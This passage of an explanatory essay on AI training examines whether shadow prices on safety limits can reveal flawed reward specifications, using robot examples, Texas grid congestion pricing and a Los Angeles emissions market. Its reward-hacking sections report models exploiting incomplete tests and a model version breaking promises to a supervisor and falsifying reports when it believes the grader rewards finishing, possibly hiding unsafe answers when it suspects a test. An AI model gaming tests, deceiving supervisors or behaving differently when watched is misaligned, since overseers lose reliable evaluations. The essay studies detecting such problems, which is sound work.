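A model may be able to explain how to fool its evaluator before it does so regularly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems graded by an incomplete test program, which the model could exploit in three ways. At each checkpoint they showed the model the same set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Their warning score was the share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well.

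The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and hacking passed 25% for good at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the results, although they say the order holds for nearby values. Stronger evidence comes from comparing checkpoints that all hacked on less than 5% of problems and so would have looked equally safe by a plain count of hacks. Twenty steps later, the checkpoints with low scores were still hacking at about 5%, while those with high scores had reached 37%.

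Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward during training by switching to a complete set of tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%, but the warning score hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Under the complete tests, a cheating solution earned little or nothing, so the shadow price of a limit on cheating would have been near zero. That price would have been accurate for the repaired task, but it would not have shown how quickly the model could start cheating again. The warning score reflected what the model had learned, so it would have been a false alarm for anyone checking whether the task still needed repair.

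The experiment covers only programming and three known exploits. The questions also require a collection of cheating solutions, so they can't warn of an exploit nobody has thought of yet.

### How strongly a model responds to reward

The same reward can affect two models differently, as it did with the twelve office agents given identical targets. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.

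They applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that would let it finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
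| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also responded more strongly in a test about falsifying reports. Later versions again tended to side with the grader on harmless questions of programming style, while their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in some programming tests but weaker or uncertain in others.

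This result is a problem for counting bad behavior as a warning. If the late version believed that a test graded honesty, an engineer would see few broken promises and might conclude that training had not encouraged them. A shadow price avoids this problem if it is calculated from a known reward and a fixed set of possible answers, because neither depends on what the model believes about the grader. A shadow price calculated from sampled answers could be as misleading as a count, because a model that suspects a test may not give the unsafe answers.

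Højmark and colleagues expect such behavior to grow because following the grader's preferences works in many environments. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a mathematical toy model, where more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Enough diversity in the model can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

Prices computed for one task at a time could miss this effect. Suppose that guessing what the grader checks earns 0.1 extra points in each of 50 environments, while a trick earns 2 extra points in just one of them. The trick's price in that environment is far higher than the price of guessing in any environment, but over one pass through all 50, guessing earns 5 extra points and the trick earns 2.

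Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. It describes quantitatively how training makes a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it across several training pipelines and models. Such a framework could help engineers follow a habit that spreads across many tasks, while a shadow price applies to one limit in one training problem.

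### Comparing the signals

The main practical differences are what an engineer must know beforehand and how early the warning comes:

| Signal | Needed in advance | When it arrives | Names the responsible requirement? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price from a penalty sweep | A cost function and a limit | After trial training, before deployment | Yes | Dozens of training runs |
| Price from the starting model | A cost function, a limit and β | Before training | Yes | One large batch of scored answers |
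| Logged multiplier | A cost function and a limit | After conduct exceeds the limit | Yes | Almost nothing extra |
| Deng and colleagues' simulator | A known loophole and a hack detector | Before the planned run | No, but it can identify influential problems | About 133 processor-hours, plus sampling |
| EleutherAI's importance sampling | Examples of exploits | Early in training | No, only the type of exploit | Training a copy and sampling at each checkpoint |
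| Akter and colleagues' stress tests | Features that a model might exploit | A median of three checkpoints before visible decline | Partly: it separates format from content | 2.1% to 4.2% more computing |
| Wang and colleagues' TRACE | The reward, but no named exploit | During training | No | Several forced answers per problem |
| Beigi and colleagues' questions | Known exploits and complete tests | About 40 steps before sustained hacking | No, only the type of exploit | Questions and judging at each checkpoint |
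| Højmark and colleagues' belief test | A conflict between the grader and another authority | At any saved checkpoint | No | 36 retrained copies per checkpoint in the style tests |

Only the prices are in units of reward and attached to a requirement that the designer wrote down, which makes them useful for deciding how to repair a task. If half of a model's answers tamper with the tests, the designer can tell from the count that something is wrong, but not how large a penalty would remove the incentive. For a model that solves 5% of the problems honestly, the price gives the size of that penalty as 2.85 points. If the model improves until it solves half of them honestly, any penalty above 1.5 points is enough.

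A shadow price also measures how much reward would be lost by enforcing a requirement, which a count of violations can't. In the text games, a count would have caused serious alarm about the agent trained on points, while the low shadow price would have shown that most of its excess misconduct could be stopped with little loss of reward.

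## Does a high price mean the specification is wrong?

A price helps an engineer choose a repair only if something needs repairing. Suppose an engineer has mapped the delivery robot's frontier, ruled out measurement error, and is sure that collisions have a shadow price of 20, which the company thinks is high. The engineer still doesn't know whether anything is wrong or, if so, what it is.

A high price isn't alarming in itself. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses multipliers to set prices on the steps a question-answering system takes and the amount of text it reads. A high price on text means only that reading more would improve the answers. The arithmetic is the same for collisions, so any reason for alarm has to come from something other than the price.

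### Five explanations and how to test them

At least five things could produce the robot's price:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for something nobody wants | Loosen the limit slightly, retrain, and ask customers to judge the deliveries that changed | Customers don't value the extra speed |
| The cost counts harmless events | Watch recordings of a random sample of collisions | Most are brushes with leaves |
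| The limit is arbitrary | Trace where the number came from and estimate the harm of a collision independently | Nobody can defend 0.05 against 0.02 or 0.10 |
| Training has missed a better policy | Keep the specification and change the learner, for example with a new algorithm or human demonstrations | The robot earns more at the same collision rate |
| Safety is expensive | Check that the other experiments find nothing, then simulate a physical change such as a wider pavement | The price falls only when the streets change |

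The first two experiments also give a corrected price. If customers value a fast delivery at 1 unit more than a slow one, rather than the 4 units in the reward, the price should be 1/0.2 = 5. If nine in ten recorded collisions on the fast route are brushes with leaves, the true rate is 0.02 per trip. The robot could then take the fast route every time and stay within the limit, so the price should be zero.

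In this task the price is 20 for every limit below 0.2, so it can't reveal that a limit is arbitrary, but an independent estimate of harm can. If a collision does 50 units of harm, a fast trip does 10 units of harm on average to gain 4 units of reward, so the limit should be zero. If a collision does 5 units of harm, the robot should always take the fast route. No fixed amount of harm per collision makes 0.05 better than every other limit. A designer could still defend that limit if harm grows faster than the number of collisions, perhaps because residents will put up with an occasional bump but would ban the robots after many.

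The hardest explanation to establish is that safe behavior necessarily earns much less reward, because a failed search for a better policy doesn't prove that none exists. In a small problem, an exact solver can determine whether one does, but for a neural network the engineer can only report how thorough the search was.

### A better route with the same specification

Suppose the robot now discovers a route along a canal that earns 9.5 and causes 0.02 collisions per trip. The best policy within the limit takes the canal on five trips in six and the fast route on the other, which raises the average reward from 7 to about 9.58. Replacing a canal trip with a fast one now gains only 0.5 units of reward for 0.18 more collisions, so the price falls from 20 to about 2.8. The reward, cost, limit and streets haven't changed, so the price of 20 was accurate for the routes the robot knew but too high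 for the task.

A better policy doesn't always lower the price, though. With a limit of 0.01, the same discovery raises it from 20 to 175, because the first few collisions now give access to a very good route. The attainable reward still rises, from 6.2 to 7.75. So to check whether training had missed something, the engineer should compare rewards at the same limit, not prices.

### Loosen the limit or hold it?

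Some researchers respond to a high price by loosening the limit. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, treat each limit as a provisional one that training may adjust. The designer chooses a function h(u), the cost of loosening the limit by u, and training looks for the point where a little more loosening would gain exactly as much as it costs:

h′(u) = λ\*(d + u).

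As the limit loosens, the price on the right can't rise because the frontier is concave, and the marginal cost on the left can't fall because h is convex. The two sides therefore meet, at a single point if h is strictly convex. The algorithm finds where they meet by updating u alongside the multiplier, raising u while the multiplier is above h′(u) and lowering u otherwise.

With h(u) = 200u², the limit loosens until the marginal penalty, 400u, equals the shadow price of 20. This gives u = 0.05, which raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.10. The robot then takes the fast route on half its trips and earns an average of 8 per trip. The company gains 1 unit of reward per trip, and the loss from loosening the limit is 0.5 under the designer's function. The robot is now allowed to cause twice as many collisions.

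Ding, Huan and Ribeiro's *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the method to reinforcement learning and proves that the algorithms converge. They argue that designers often can't know the right limit in advance, for instance when several users share a budget or when people's preferences vary. Their version also allows for limits that started out too loose. Hounie and colleagues' fine-tuning method in *Every Sample Counts* uses the same kind of quadratic cost for loosening limits, and they note that raising this cost further and further restores the original limits.

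An engineer who reads the price as a safety warning would instead keep the limit at 0.05 and change the task. The company could reward speed less, send the robot out when the streets are quieter, or look for another route.

The choice depends on whether the company trusts the reward or the limit more. If it loosens the limit according to the price, it accepts the reward's value for a fast trip and treats the limit as a rough guess. If it holds the limit, it treats the reward as more likely to be wrong. The table shows the effect of the same loosening rule, h(u) = 200u², in four versions of the task.

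| Version of the task | Price at a limit of 0.05 | Limit after loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 0.10 |
| A typing error sets the fast route's reward at 30 instead of 10 | 120 | 0.20 |
| The robot has learned the canal route | 2.8 | 0.057 |
| The slow route causes 0.06 collisions | None, because the limit is infeasible | 0.12 |

Loosening works best in the last row, where it replaces an infeasible limit with one the robot can meet.

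In the second row, loosening the limit makes a typing error worse. The error raises the price so much that the limit stops restricting the robot, which then takes the fast route on every trip. In the first and third rows, the robot that failed to find the canal gets nearly twice the collision allowance of the robot that found it. Even a change of units matters, since doubling every reward would move the original robot's limit to 0.15 unless the designer also doubled h.

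Keeping the limit can also be a mistake. If most of the recorded collisions are with leaves, the limit is slowing deliveries mainly to avoid harmless contact. And if the company cuts the bonus for a fast trip from 4 to 1, the price drops from 20 to 5, but customers who want speed are no better off, because the reward just gives less weight to their delays.

I would be inclined to keep a limit that came from injury data or a law, but less inclined to keep one that came from a benchmark's default settings.

 

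The source of the reward matters too. A count of delivered parcels is harder to get wrong than a score from a learned model, which training can push beyond its useful range.

The choice of h is also a judgment about harm that someone has to justify. With 200u², the first small loosening adds almost no penalty, so every limit with a positive price loosens at least slightly. A designer who wants a firmer limit could use 50u + 200u², which keeps the limit unchanged unless the price exceeds 50.

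Capping the multiplier has a similar effect. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues prove that a cap is equivalent to a constant penalty for each unit of loosening, which tends to loosen a few limits and leave the rest alone. The price of the robot's limit is 20, so the limit would hold with a cap of 25 but give way completely with a cap of 15.

### How the Texas grid handles high prices

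Grid operators already use caps like this. ERCOT, which runs the power grid for most of Texas, uses software to find the cheapest mix of generators that keeps the flow on each transmission line within its limit. A line's shadow price is how much total cost would rise if its limit were one megawatt lower. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) sets caps from $2,800 per megawatt, for low-voltage lines that would overload if other equipment failed, to $5,251, for overloads that don't depend on a failure. Once the price reaches the cap, the software lets the flow exceed the limit. Operators can then relieve the line in other ways, such as rerouting power or starting more generators.

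ERCOT attributes a high price to the available generators having little effect on the line, and doesn't take it as evidence of a bad limit. Suppose that shifting 1 megawatt of output from one generator to another lowers the flow on a line by only 0.02 megawatts. Lowering the flow by 1 megawatt then requires shifting 50 megawatts, and if the second generator charges $90 more per megawatt-hour, the shadow price is $4,500.

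A high price alone doesn't trigger a review either. ERCOT classifies a constraint as "irresolvable" if the overload lasts more than two consecutive hours on more than four days in a row, or totals more than 20 hours in any 30 days. It then recalculates the cap on the constraint's shadow price, and the new cap can be lower than the standard one but not higher.

A second threshold depends on money. For each quarter-hour when an irresolvable constraint binds, ERCOT takes the electricity price at the generator best placed to relieve the line and subtracts a standard operating cost. It adds up these margins over the year. If the total passes $95,000 per megawatt, which would take 95 hours at a margin of $1,000 per megawatt-hour, ERCOT lowers the cap to $2,000 or less and starts four reviews:

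| Deadline | What ERCOT must do, where feasible |
|---|---|
| 10 business days | Review equipment outages and recall those that contribute to the overload |
| 30 days | Develop operating plans to reduce congestion |
| 90 days | Identify automatic protection systems or transmission projects |
| Next annual transmission plan | Review the constraint in detail and identify projects to prevent a recurrence |

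These reviews are mostly about how to relieve the line, which makes sense if the cause is real scarcity. The recent cases fit that assumption. ERCOT's *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) lists nine constraints that remained irresolvable for 2026 and removes none from the previous list. Eight of them involve equipment that would overload if other equipment failed. For example, losing a transformer at Fredericksburg would overload one at Gillespie.

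But the way people write constraints can also inflate prices. ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) covers a proposal from the Lower Colorado River Authority, a Texas utility, about power lines that would overload after any of several failures. Operators may activate a separate constraint for each failure, and each constraint adds its own shadow price to local electricity prices. The utility argues that customers then pay more for no benefit, and proposes activating only the constraint with the largest overload. An ERCOT subcommittee endorsed the proposal in July 2026, although one company had objected to dropping constraints that the software can resolve.

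The same fault could occur in AI training. If a designer accidentally entered the robot's collision limit twice, the two multipliers would add up to the original price of 20, and the robot would behave as before. But if the limit were infeasible and each multiplier had a cap of 30, both would rise to 30, and the robot would face a penalty of 60 per collision. An engineer would find the mistake by reading the list of constraints, because a single limit with a higher cap could also produce a total of 60.

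Training engineers could borrow ERCOT's practice of reviewing persistent violations on a deadline. Checking the limit itself would be harder, because a power line's limit reflects the physical capacity of equipment, while a limit on collisions or harmful answers is a decision about what people should tolerate.

### A price spike in Southern California

RECLAIM, an emissions market in the Los Angeles area, shows how several explanations for a high price can be true at once. Factories and power plants had to hold credits for the pollution they emitted, and the total allowed fell every year, so the credit price acted as a shadow price on the pollution limit. Credit prices rose between 2000 and 2001 and some facilities had trouble meeting their limits, so the US Environmental Protection Agency investigated the causes (EPA, 2015).

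Part of the problem was that pollution controls take time to install. In January 2001, staff at the regional air regulator, South Coast AQMD (2001), expected prices to fall once companies had installed them, and recommended changing the rules to steady prices in the meantime. The polluters were like the robot before it learned the canal route, except that they knew of a better option and couldn't use it yet.

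The market's design also contributed. In a slide presentation, Wyman pointed out that companies couldn't save credits for later years and that the market had no safety valve, such as a price ceiling. Credit prices also pushed up electricity prices, because the most expensive generator set the price for everyone, and in the summer of 2000 that generator was often buying credits. Wyman cites a draft estimate by state energy staff that this added between $500 million and $2 billion to the cost of power that summer.

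Economists later found that owners of power plants in the region paid significantly more for credits than other buyers did, which is consistent with using expensive credits to help drive up electricity prices. If so, this strategy also raised the credit price, making it overstate the cost of cutting pollution.

These causes called for different remedies. Companies needed time to install controls, while adding the missing safety valve required a rule change. The regulator couldn't have worked out from the credit price alone how much each cause mattered.

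### What makes a specification wrong

To decide whether a specification is wrong, an engineer needs a definition of "wrong" that doesn't depend on the price. Mechergui and Sreedharan, in *Expectation Alignment*, start from what a person expects the system to do. They write each expectation as a condition on how often the system visits certain states, such as

Σ x(s) ≤ k, summed over the states s in a chosen set,

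where x(s) is the share of discounted time that the system spends in state s. For a place the robot must never enter, k is zero. The person then writes a reward that would produce the expected behavior if their beliefs about the system and its surroundings were correct. The reward is *misspecified* if, in the real environment, at least one optimal policy violates at least one expectation.

That definition covers a reward without a cost limit, but it can be extended to the best policies within a limit. Suppose one designer expects the delivery robot to take the fast route on at most 30% of trips. The robot takes it on 25%, so the specification is fine. Another designer expects the robot never to take the fast route past the school, so the same specification is wrong. The price is 20 in both cases. In the earlier example of the marble lobby, the price of collisions was zero and the specification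 was wrong.

So besides the price, the engineer needs a record of what people expected, preferably from before training, and observations of what the best policies do in the real environment. Nobody can list every expectation, but some questions about them are unnecessary. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that a person can't have meant to forbid a state if their own picture of the task allows an optimal policy to visit it. Their algorithm uses the written reward to infer what the person may have expected, and then asks the person about it.

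Sometimes rewriting the reward can't help. In one of their examples, an agent can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mistaken each switch for the other, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor will make the agent press the unsafe switch. Someone has to correct the supervisor's belief, which neither loosening nor holding a limit would do.

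Two policies can also make almost the same trade-off even when only one of them is acceptable. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulated a drone ship that discovers it has lost a sailor overboard. Searching uses fuel that the ship needs to return to port. Over 1,000 simulated cases, they varied the weight on rescue against the weight on returning safely, which traced a curve much like a return-cost frontier. Some of the policies on it turned back after spotting the sailor, which most people would find unacceptable. A policy that never abandoned a sailor it had spotted performed nearly as well on both measures. An engineer who looked only at the curve and its slope would have had little reason to prefer that policy.

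Jones and colleagues also distinguish rules that contradict each other from rules that conflict only because fuel, time or some other resource is short. Designers can often find contradictions by examining the rules before deployment, but they can't anticipate every shortage because shortages depend on the situation.

### The evidence so far

Hounie and colleagues' work on resilient learning comes closest to directly testing whether high multipliers reveal bad requirements. They made versions of a dataset of handwritten digits by randomly rotating, shifting or resizing the images, then required a classifier to keep its error low under all of these changes, including those irrelevant to the version it was learning. Training loosened the irrelevant requirements considerably more than the relevant one. Because the penalty for loosening was quadratic, the amount of loosening at the solution is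 proportional to the multiplier, so the irrelevant requirements should also have had the higher multipliers.

Loosening the requirements also improved accuracy. On the shifted digits, accuracy was 94.6% with no requirements, 93.7% with strict ones and 95.2% with loosened ones. Loosened requirements gave the highest accuracy of the three on all five versions of the dataset.

High multipliers picked out irrelevant requirements in the first experiment, but in Hounie and colleagues' other main experiment they picked out the clients most in need of help. Many clients, each with its own data, trained a shared model, and the model's error for any client could not be much higher than the average. Training loosened this requirement most for clients with many examples from rare classes. On a dataset of clothing images, the researchers ranked the clients by accuracy with and without loosening and compared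 those with the same rank. In one setting, loosening raised accuracy at 92% of ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, but lowered it at others by as much as 23.3 points. The clients the model served badly thus lost the protection that the requirement was meant to give them.

More recently, in *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero and colleagues predicted multipliers for examples that the model had not trained on, then imposed the corresponding limits. Limits on groups of examples with higher predicted multipliers tended to raise the model's loss more, although the relationship was weaker on a varied set of AI-agent tasks. This supports reading the multiplier as a price, a measure of how sensitive the loss is to a limit. But the experiment included no known mistakes, so it didn't test whether high multipliers identify them.

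No published study appears to have tested whether shadow prices can distinguish faulty specifications from sound ones. Researchers could adapt the corrupted-label test suggested earlier by planting faults in some tasks, such as a reward for useless speed or a sensor that counts leaves. In some of the correct tasks, the safety limit would need to reduce reward as much as it does in the faulty ones. Otherwise, shadow prices could appear to detect faults when they only show how much the limit reduces reward.
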